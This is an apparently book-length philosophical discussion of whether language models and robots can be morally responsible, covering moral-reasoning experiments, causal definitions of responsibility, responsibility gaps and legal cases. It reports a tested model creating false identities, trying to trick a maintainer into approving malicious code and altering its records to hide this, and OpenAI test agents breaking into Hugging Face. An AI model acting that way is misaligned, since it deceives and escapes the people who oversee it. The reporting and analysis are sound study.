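5. So language models aren't morally responsible.

The title refers to how a model produces text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the program then usually draws one at random using those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers. Keshet denies that this makes the model an author that chose one answer over another.

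The random draw that selects a model's words doesn't seem to be a choice, but an earlier part of the process might be. Suppose we ask a model whether a porter should return a wallet, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.97. In about three runs out of 100 it will say "no", though nothing in the model favoured that answer. If we add that the owner has told the porter to keep the wallet, the probability of "yes" falls to 0.10. The draw can't explain this fall, because the added information changed the probability before the draw took place. We could also remove the randomness by always taking the most probable word.

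Keshet denies this too. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is faulty, but it isn't mistaken, because the number means nothing to it. Keshet thinks a model's words are like that number, because the model has learned how words go together without learning what they refer to. Newer models write out steps of reasoning and may compare several solutions before they answer. Keshet replies that these models select by likelihood, consistency or somebody else's scoring rule, and don't recognise reasons *as* reasons. If Keshet is right, the models would fail even a compatibilist's test for free will.

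One problem is that a statistical description of a system can be compatible with a description in terms of reasons. The porter recognises reasons as reasons, although no neuron in the porter's brain does. Keshet also describes training as learning to predict human text, with no sampling involved. This is true of the first stage, but developers now usually add *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning doesn't give a model commitments, but it does make it risky to infer what a finished model can do from its initial training to predict words.

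No experiment on a language model can test the claims about what responsibility, commitment and free will require, because those are claims about the concepts. The claim about what models lack is partly empirical. For example, Keshet says that a model may tell one user to keep promises and help another to justify breaking them, with no ability to reconcile the two answers. Researchers can check that, and can also check whether a model's behaviour follows moral reasons in a sensible pattern. It is much less clear how anyone could check whether a model's states mean something *to the model*. Keshet says that the right functional organisation wouldn't be enough, and takes no position on the physical basis of intrinsic intentionality, so it is hard to say what finding would count for or against a model having it.

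In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) accepts that no behavioural test could settle the matter. On this view, making a commitment means occupying a position in a practice where other people can challenge you and hold you to what you said. Language models don't occupy that position, and making them more capable wouldn't put them there. This resembles Feinberg's view that rules make someone a responsible agent, and Gardner's reply applies again, since giving a baby the position would only create a fiction. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might include artificial systems. The designers of such an institution would need to know which systems were fit to join it, and that would depend on those systems' abilities.

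### How models respond to moral cases

For the porters, responding to reasons meant both noticing them (receptivity) and acting on them (reactivity). Most experiments on language models have tested receptivity.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 12 moral stories from earlier research. The human answer to each story was the best of several written by members of the public, and 590 judges compared the answers in pairs. Four of the six models did significantly better than the public at picking out the morally relevant features. GPT-4o did best, with an advantage equivalent to winning about 58% of its comparisons with the human answers.

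Those stories left out most irrelevant details, which made the morally relevant features easier to identify. A porter who finds a wallet has to notice the owner's need among details such as the carpet, the time and the noise from the bar. Kilov and colleagues therefore wrote 12 new stories that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. Several models now did significantly *worse* than people at identifying them. All six models are well out of date, so the result is weak evidence about the best ones today. But it does show that a high score on stories with few irrelevant details is poor evidence of receptivity. Neither experiment tested reactivity, because the models only had to answer questions.

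In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested how nine leading models would act in simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that it should intervene at once. Another job tempts the model to sell a costlier plan to a confused elderly customer, and in a third, it must decide how much to tell a bank's customer about the use of personal data. Libert and colleagues considered either choice defensible in each dilemma, so they scored only whether a model chose coherently.

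Libert and colleagues wrote each dilemma in five wordings that kept every morally relevant fact the same, and at five levels of seriousness. The leak, for example, ranged from a contained breach to one that would poison a nature reserve and a nearby school. A coherent agent should do the same thing whatever the wording. As the leak gets worse, the agent may always intervene, never intervene, or start intervening at some point, but it shouldn't start, stop and start again. They also included versions in which everyone affected preferred one option and the people in charge had permitted it. With repetitions, each model made 10,500 decisions.

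None of the nine models was coherent across all three jobs. In the most extreme case, rewording a dilemma changed how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points, a shift too large for random sampling to explain. The model almost always took the action under one wording and almost never under the other, so it was responding very reliably to something that didn't matter. It resembles Eric, who thought that $1,000 was too much for a ticket but $1,001 wasn't.

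Sensitivity to wording mainly suggests a failure of receptivity. The tests with rising stakes and with a clearly better option test receptivity and reactivity together, because a model that does the wrong thing may have missed the reason or may have recognized it without acting on it. The hotel's records left the same doubt about Marek.

The 99-point shift was the largest, not a typical one, and there was no human comparison group. People's answers to hard dilemmas also vary with the wording, though probably not by that much. Libert and colleagues' conclusion that agents built from language models aren't yet the sort of thing we can meaningfully align with human values therefore seems too strong. They also found that a model's success in one job didn't predict its success in another, which suggests that some models have what Whittle would call a local ability without the global one. Even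 the local ability may depend on the settings, since in a further check, changing the amount of randomness in the sampling moved the rate of violations by up to 48 points.

Other researchers have looked inside models for the mechanisms behind moral judgment, much as neuroscientists have looked in the brain. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied 14 fairly small models whose internals can be inspected, in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They used 227 pairs of short phrases, and the two phrases in each pair differed in one respect. In a moral pair, for example, someone comforts a crying child in one phrase and mocks the child in the other. Other pairs differed in manners, prudence, taste or the quality of someone's evidence.

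On average across the models, the components that changed moral answers were as important for these other judgments as for moral ones when the prompt contained the word "morally", and slightly more important when it didn't. When Liga and colleagues disabled ten of these components, the difference the models normally made between acceptable and unacceptable conduct shrank by 37 to 39% in a separate set of 400 scenarios. Disabling ten random components reduced it by only 1 to 3%. Some other internal features that had looked moral turned out to respond mostly to the word "morally".

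The models therefore seem to have no special machinery for morality, but that doesn't count against their having the ability, just as the porter uses the same muscles to lift a trunk and to push a stuck door. When Liga and colleagues asked the models what a phrase was a matter of, they favoured the same standard as human annotators 81 to 92% of the time. This suggests that they can tell the standards apart, which is evidence of some receptivity. The intervention is also some evidence that the models meet List's causal-control condition, because changing how a model evaluated a phrase changed its answer. But the models only judged short phrases, and the experiment doesn't show that they would act on those judgments.

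An incident that Fourie describes shows how far an agent's actions might diverge from its judgment. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing the cyber-security skills of Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. The model created several false identities and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered the record of what it had done to make its actions look harmless. The cover-up is hard to explain unless something in the model registered how other people would view its behaviour. The man with the brain tumour hid his behaviour for a similar reason. But a confidence trickster can also anticipate how other people will view his behaviour, and nothing in the incident suggests that the model gave their reasons any weight beyond what it needed to avoid being caught.

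### Whether the agent has to feel anything

Some people would say that no pattern of behaviour could be enough, because a machine that feels nothing can't care about anyone. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that a language model might have some moral competence if that is only the capacity to identify moral considerations and reach suitable judgments, but that current models don't have it if it also takes motivation and concern for others.

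Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms can't be moral agents because they aren't conscious. She compares them to what philosophers call *zombies*, imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but have no experiences, which she thinks couldn't be moral agents either. On her view, you have to know what pain feels like to understand what it means to hurt someone. An algorithm may have a list of "values" with a number beside each one, but it doesn't value anything because it feels nothing, and so it can't act for moral reasons.

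A functionalist would ask what the feeling *does*. When the porter imagines the guest's distress, the feeling draws his attention to the guest's need and gives that need more weight against the temptation to keep the money. If some state in the robot did both just as reliably, in new situations as well as familiar ones, the robot would recognise the reason and act on it, which is all that our definition of responsible agency requires. List similarly thinks we can describe free will entirely from the outside, so a zombie could have it.

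People also differ in how much their decisions depend on feeling. Someone born unable to feel pain can still learn why other people mind it. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined an "altruistic psychopath", who feels nothing about other people's troubles but has decided on principle to give them a high priority. It would be odd to say that this person couldn't be responsible for robbing us. Véliz could reply that both people are conscious and know from their own lives what it is for something to matter. That is a fair point, so the examples only show that *particular* feelings are unnecessary for responsibility.

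Consciousness may matter more for blame than for the ability. If Gideon Rosen is right that resentment includes the thought that someone deserves to suffer, it makes no sense to resent something that can't suffer. The robot could then have everything that makes the porter a responsible agent and still not be a proper target of the same kind of blame.

### Beckers's definition

Sander Beckers leaves aside most of these questions and asks which *outcomes* an agent is responsible for. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, gives a definition precise enough for a machine to apply to its own decisions. It uses *causal models*, which represent a situation as a set of variables with equations saying how some depend on others. An agent that did *a* is responsible for an outcome if two conditions hold:

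1. *The causal condition*: doing *a* caused the outcome. Roughly, *a* was a necessary part of some set of facts that was enough to bring the outcome about, and some alternative to *a* wouldn't have caused it by the same route.
2. *The epistemic condition*: by the agent's own estimate, some alternative would have made the outcome less likely. If an alternative would have left the outcome equally likely, it is enough that it would have made the agent less likely to be a cause of it.

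Suppose the robot porter can leave a trunk in a corridor or put it in a storeroom. A guest is about to come past and will trip if the trunk is there and the light is out. The robot estimates a 30% chance that the light is out. It leaves the trunk in the corridor, the light is out, and the guest falls.

The robot meets the causal condition because the trunk and the darkness together were enough for the fall, and the darkness alone wasn't. It also meets the epistemic condition, since putting the trunk in the storeroom would have cut the chance of a fall from 0.3 to 0. Now suppose someone else had already left another trunk beside it, and the robot knew this. The guest would have tripped even if the robot had used the storeroom, so using it wouldn't have made a fall less likely. But it would have made the robot less likely to be a cause of a fall, so the robot is still responsible.

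Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. In this example, we take the amount by which the robot raised the chance of the fall, and add the amount by which it raised the chance of being a cause, multiplied by a weight α. If we choose α = 0.5, the results are:

| | Increase in chance of a fall | Increase in chance of being a cause | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the robot's trunk | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 |
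| Another trunk already there | 0 | 0.3 | 0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |

Beckers puts the chance of the outcome first because of cases like this one. An assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that a colleague will set off a bomb. The bomb is wired so that flipping his own switch makes the explosion certain but lowers the chance that his choice will be a cause of it from 60% to 40%. If responsibility depended only on whether he had minimized his chance of being a cause, he would escape it by guaranteeing the explosion.

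The definition handles such cases well, but it doesn't establish whether the robot is a responsible agent. Most theories also require that the agent had the right sort of control. Beckers assumes that an AI system has this control whenever its program is running correctly, a condition that a chess computer could meet. The definition doesn't require the robot to see a guest's fall as a reason against leaving the trunk there, and the robot would be equally responsible for making a guest smile. Beckers intends this, since he treats responsibility as weaker than blame and as a precondition for it.

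The epistemic condition is harder to accept as it stands, because it depends on what the agent actually believed. If the robot's designers had given it no way to estimate whether the corridor was dark, and it assumed that the light was always on, it wouldn't be responsible for the fall by this condition. Neither would a human porter who assumed the same because he couldn't be bothered to look, yet most of us would call him negligent.

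## Holding artificial agents responsible

A guest who trips over a trunk in a dark corridor can complain to the porter who left it there. If the porter is human, the complaint may sting, and he may check the light next time. The guest could make the same complaint to a robot porter, and one built on a language model would probably apologise, but it's less clear that the complaint would sting or change what the robot does next time.

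McGeer, Pettit and Vargas hold that blame helps people become and stay sensitive to moral reasons. This seems to require that whoever is blamed still exists later, remembers the complaint, cares about it, and changes because they understand it. A machine could meet none of these conditions and still be able to recognise and act on moral reasons, because its makers might have given it that ability in some other way. Blaming such a machine would do nothing to build or maintain the ability.

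### Whom the complaint reaches

Suppose 300 hotels each have a robot running a copy of the same language model, and the robot in Lisbon reads a guest's letters. All 300 copies have the same *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. If reading the letters revealed a disregard for privacy, the other 299 robots have it too, though they did nothing. In Watson's terms, the act therefore seems attributable to the model, while the robot in Lisbon seems accountable for it. This problem rarely arises with people, because no two people are so alike.

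Memory is a separate problem. A language model has no record of earlier conversations unless its developers have added memory. Forgetting the *act* needn't matter much. A porter who was too drunk to remember insulting a guest can still hear about it in the morning and resolve to drink less. But if he also forgot every complaint within the hour, complaining would be useless. Engineers can deal with this by saving the complaint in a file that the robot reads before each shift, but they can also delete the file or replace the robot's software with last week's copy.

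Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, regard humans' lasting aversion to loss as a decisive difference between people and machines. Courts and employers rely on people's aversion to losing their liberty, health or status. But developers, operators and hackers can all change what a digital system avoids, or erase its memory of why it avoided it.

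That is a good reason not to rely on a machine's aversions, but a weaker reason to deny that it has them now. Similarly, a surgeon could remove the porter's muscles, but the porter is still strong until that happens.

### What the machine has to lose

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed in 2004 that people could censure a misbehaving artificial agent by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson reply that these measures are just take-downs, like those security software performs on a virus, and that we don't hold a fly responsible by swatting it. A program need not fear its own deletion, or even represent it.

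The scores developers use in reinforcement learning aren't penalties in the relevant sense either. Training with them is more like breeding docile dogs than scolding a disobedient one, because another program uses the scores to adjust the model's weights, and this works whether or not the model registers them.

An agent with goals may still have something to lose. A robot that aims to return lost wallets can't return any while it is switched off, so the threat of a shutdown might influence it. But the threat doesn't give it a moral reason to leave letters alone, just as a smack didn't give Campbell's dog one. The young porter in McGeer and Pettit's account, by contrast, minds what the guest thinks. Masclet and colleagues found that players contributed more when others could send them points that had no monetary value. Researchers could try something similar with artificial agents by sending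 them disapproval that affects neither their scores nor their chance of being switched off. A model that has learned from human writing and human ratings might well respond, but it would be hard to say whether it minded the disapproval or had only learned how people who mind it behave.

### Persuasion and repair

A guest can stop the hotel's robot from reading letters by explaining why letters are private, or engineers can retrain the model on thousands of examples in which a robot leaves letters alone.

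Retraining a robot is more like repair than persuasion, because the engineers, not the robot, decide whether a complaint is sound. The difference shows when the complaint is a bad one. Suppose a guest is furious that the robot read the address on a parcel it was delivering. A porter who understands privacy can see that this complaint is unfounded, but retraining would install a rule against reading addresses just as easily as a rule against reading letters.

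The result of a repair may still be an ability. If the retrained robot also leaves diaries and unlocked phones alone, and accepts that it may open a letter when the guest asks it to, it seems to have become more receptive to a reason. Human upbringing also includes much habit training before a child understands its point. Some training methods fall in between. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to written principles, then trained it on the rewritten answers. The researchers chose the principles, but what the model learned depended partly on how it applied them.

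| Response to a robot that read a letter | How long the change lasts | Whether the robot must grasp the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining in conversation why it was wrong | Usually until the conversation ends | Plausibly yes |
| Saving the explanation in the robot's memory | Until somebody deletes it | Plausibly yes |
| Retraining the model on better examples | Until the next retraining | No |
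| Deleting the robot's software | Permanently | No |

A person who hears a complaint can both understand it and be lastingly changed by it. A single complaint tends not to have both effects on current machines, because explanations are soon lost and lasting changes mostly come from retraining. A saved explanation is the closest to human blame, and engineers could in principle make such memories harder to erase.

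In practice, people usually complain to the company using the artificial agent. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerns Jake Moffatt, a customer in British Columbia whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about refunds. When Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot, an employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The complaint reached a person who could understand it and whose employer could fix the chatbot.

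### The responsibility gap

If blaming the robot achieves little, we can blame the people who made or used it. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this is sometimes unfair. With an ordinary machine, we hold the operator responsible if the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer if it doesn't. Both practices assume that whoever we hold responsible had control. A *responsibility gap* is a harm done by a machine that, on this argument, no human can fairly be held responsible for, because nobody had enough control over what the machine did.

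One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer built the lift correctly but couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The mistake isn't necessarily a defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

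Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. When such a weapon commits what would be a war crime, he thought it could be unfair to blame its programmers, who may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, or the officer who sent it out, who didn't choose the targets. The weapon itself can't suffer, so he thought nobody could punish it. He concluded that using these weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone be responsible for each killing.

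The usual reply is that designers and users still control whether to release a machine, where to use it and how closely to watch it. Suppose a hotel chain's robots make 50,000 deliveries a month, and one in 10,000 goes to the wrong guest. Nobody can predict which deliveries will go wrong, but the managers can predict that about five a month will. That may be an acceptable risk if the robots carry umbrellas, but if they carry medicines, the managers are to blame for running the service. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, accepting that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* the lift without adequate warnings.

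If the risk was reasonable, it isn't obvious that anything is missing when nobody is to blame. Matthias also describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control and loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is responsible for that loss, and society bears the cost. Many harms done by learning machines may be accidents of this sort.

The reply works less well when a machine fails in a way nobody had reason to expect, or when dozens of people each contributed a little to the failure. It can also lead us to blame the wrong person. Suppose the hotel appoints a night clerk to "supervise" 40 robots but gives the clerk no way to check what they are doing. Schmitz and Bryson cite Madeleine Elish's term for someone in this position, a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The clerk had no fair opportunity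 to prevent the harm, and so isn't to blame by Brink and Nelkin's standard.

### Wanting someone to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher thinks compensation is the easier part of the problem. Courts can use strict liability or make one party answer for what another did (*vicarious liability*), and governments can set up insurance funds. Retribution is harder, because a person deserves punishment only if they are culpable. For Danaher, that usually means they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent about it, not merely careless.

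Slightly shortened, the argument is:

1. When an agent causes harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment for it.
2. Robots will cause more and more harm.
3. The robots won't deserve punishment, and neither will their makers or programmers.
4. So people will want retribution where nobody deserves it.

Danaher supports the first step with evidence that people punish those who break a group's norms, even when doing so leaves them worse off, and that they fit the punishment to how blameworthy the offender seems. The claim that robots' makers won't deserve punishment is too strong. A company that deploys robots it knows are likely to injure someone is reckless, and its managers may deserve punishment in the retributivist sense. The gap remains when the makers were careful or only slightly careless.

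How much the gap matters depends on one's view of desert. Danaher is mainly pointing out a mismatch between what people want and what retributive theories allow, and doesn't object to robots or claim that the gap must be filled. For sceptics such as Pereboom, the mismatch was there all along. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the retributive intuitions themselves with a debunking argument, which explains where a belief comes from in a way that undermines our reason for trusting it. As an example of retributive anger, the paper describes how people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Even if such anger is unjustified, it can do harm, especially if people direct it at someone like the night clerk.

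### When people blame machines

In *Who is responsible?*, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) review experiments on how people divide blame between humans and robots. In one, by Furlough and colleagues, participants read about tasks that had gone wrong and divided the blame among a human, a robot and the surroundings. They blamed a robot described as autonomous almost as much as the human, and one described as non-autonomous about as much as the surroundings. In another study in the review, however, participants held a partner *more* responsible when they thought it had less agency, whether it was a human, a computer or a robot.

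In *AI in the Sky*, Bertram Malle and colleagues (2019) told people about a decision to launch or cancel a missile strike on a terrorist compound where a child was at risk. The decision-maker was a human drone pilot, an AI system or an autonomous drone. Of the participants who read about the AI, 72% were comfortable making moral judgments about it, compared with only 51% of those who read about the drone. Those who judged the machines applied the same standard to them as to the pilot, and more than 80% said that the strike should go ahead, but they blamed the machines and the pilot differently. Malle and colleagues suggest that people see a human pilot as part of a chain of command, which can help justify the pilot's decision, and are less ready to see a machine that way.

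Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants about fatal crashes in which a human and an automated system shared the driving. If only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. If both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human, so sharing control with a human seems to reduce the blame a machine receives.

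The most relevant evidence for Danaher comes from *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima et al., 2021), which reports two studies with 3,559 participants in total. People wanted to punish automated agents for harm, although they didn't attribute mental states to them. They also doubted that punishment would deter anything or give wrongdoers what they deserved, and they were unwilling to let machines own assets that a court could take away. These results fit Danaher's prediction that people will want to punish where they can find no proper target, though they cover only what people say about invented cases.

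These experiments measure only what leads people to blame machines, so they cannot show whether machines *merit* blame. Furlough's result is somewhat concerning, because if calling a robot "autonomous" is enough to move blame towards it, a company might shift blame away from itself by changing its advertising.

### Whether only humans should be held responsible

Schmitz and Bryson conclude that only humans should count as moral agents. They are writing about government offices, but their argument is general. They use "moral agent" to mean someone we should hold to account, and they assume that accountability is meant to maintain or improve society. Accountability can do this only if the agent can reliably be dissuaded and can understand and negotiate its responsibilities. Many social animals meet the first requirement, and some AI systems arguably meet part of the second, since they can process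 text. Schmitz and Bryson think only adult humans who share enough culture to communicate meet both.

Much of this fits the instrumentalist naturalism that Schlick and Jefferson defend. If responsible agents are those whom blame can make or keep sensitive to moral reasons, and blame has no lasting effect on current AI systems, then those systems aren't responsible agents. This conclusion is a fair inference from instrumentalist premises and a claim about engineering.

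On Brink and Nelkin's version of naturalism, we hold people to account because they are already responsible, so the purpose of doing so can't determine who is responsible. On their view, a machine that could recognise moral reasons and act on them would be a responsible agent even if its owner could wipe its memory.

Schmitz and Bryson also go beyond present systems, and say it could never be rational to treat digital systems as moral agents. They argue that even a machine whose motives nobody could alter would be unsuitable for government. People can restrain one another because they are roughly equal in power, but software can grow and change far faster than people can. A civil service also benefits from employing people with different moral outlooks, which copies of one system wouldn't provide. These are good reasons not to give such a machine a role in government, but we can refuse to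 give a person power over others and still hold that person responsible for what they do.

Excluding machines from moral responsibility is easier to defend as a policy. Schmitz and Bryson define an *ethics sink* as a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they have mistaken something for a moral agent. If companies could create ethics sinks by making chatbots seem human, a firm rule against holding machines responsible would protect the public. But the rule wouldn't show that no machine could have the ability required for responsibility, just as an age limit of 14 doesn't show that no 13-year-old has it.

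### What courts and legislatures have done

Legal liability and moral responsibility can each exist without the other. Under strict liability, a careful company may have to pay for harm that was nobody's fault. Someone who breaks a promise to visit a sick friend may be to blame but owes no damages. So a judgment against a company doesn't establish that anyone there deserves blame, or rule out that its machine does.

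In the Air Canada case, the chatbot told Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the date of the ticket. According to another page on the airline's website, they couldn't apply after travelling. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid $1,630.36 for two flights, and asked the airline to refund the difference from the bereavement fare. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, rejected this argument, which he said in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He treated the chatbot as part of the website, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

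The ruling found the airline, not the chatbot, at fault for negligent misrepresentation. Rivers did not need to ask what the chatbot could understand. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal isn't a court, so the decision serves better as an illustration than as a legal authority.

California has since ruled out the defence by statute. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0, and National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) lists the section among the laws in force since 1 January 2026.

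The bar seems to be mainly a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), reported no known case in which the defence had succeeded, and gave Air Canada as an example of a defendant that had tried it. (The analysis attributed the words "separate legal entity" to the airline, but they come from Rivers's summary.) Two business groups worried that the bill would keep out relevant evidence about AI systems. The final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the fault. Plaintiffs must still prove their case.

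So the section doesn't rule out responsible AI systems. An employer may have to pay for harm that an employee does at work, even though the employee is a responsible agent, and the same could be true of a company and its robot. A company can't say "the AI did it", but it can still use part of Matthias's argument and say that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do.

Foreseeability is also central to California's suit against OpenAI. In July 2026, agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, not the agents, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper safeguards or oversight and misled the public about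 it, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that it created a public nuisance. The state wants civil penalties and a change in how the company operates. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that it also wants OpenAI to give up profits from these practices.

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the break-in as evidence that capable agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", while Bonta called it the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Both descriptions could be true, just as the hotel managers can predict about five wrong deliveries a month without directing any of them.

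NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If many of those incidents happened before July, the break-in would be hard to call unforeseeable, but incidents discovered later would prove much less. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. That might show the problem is hard to prevent, but it also suggests that the laboratories know about it.

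As of early December 2026, no court has ruled on these allegations. A ruling for the state could establish that OpenAI broke the law without settling which of its managers or engineers, if any, deserve blame. That depends on what each of them knew about the risk and what they could have done about it.
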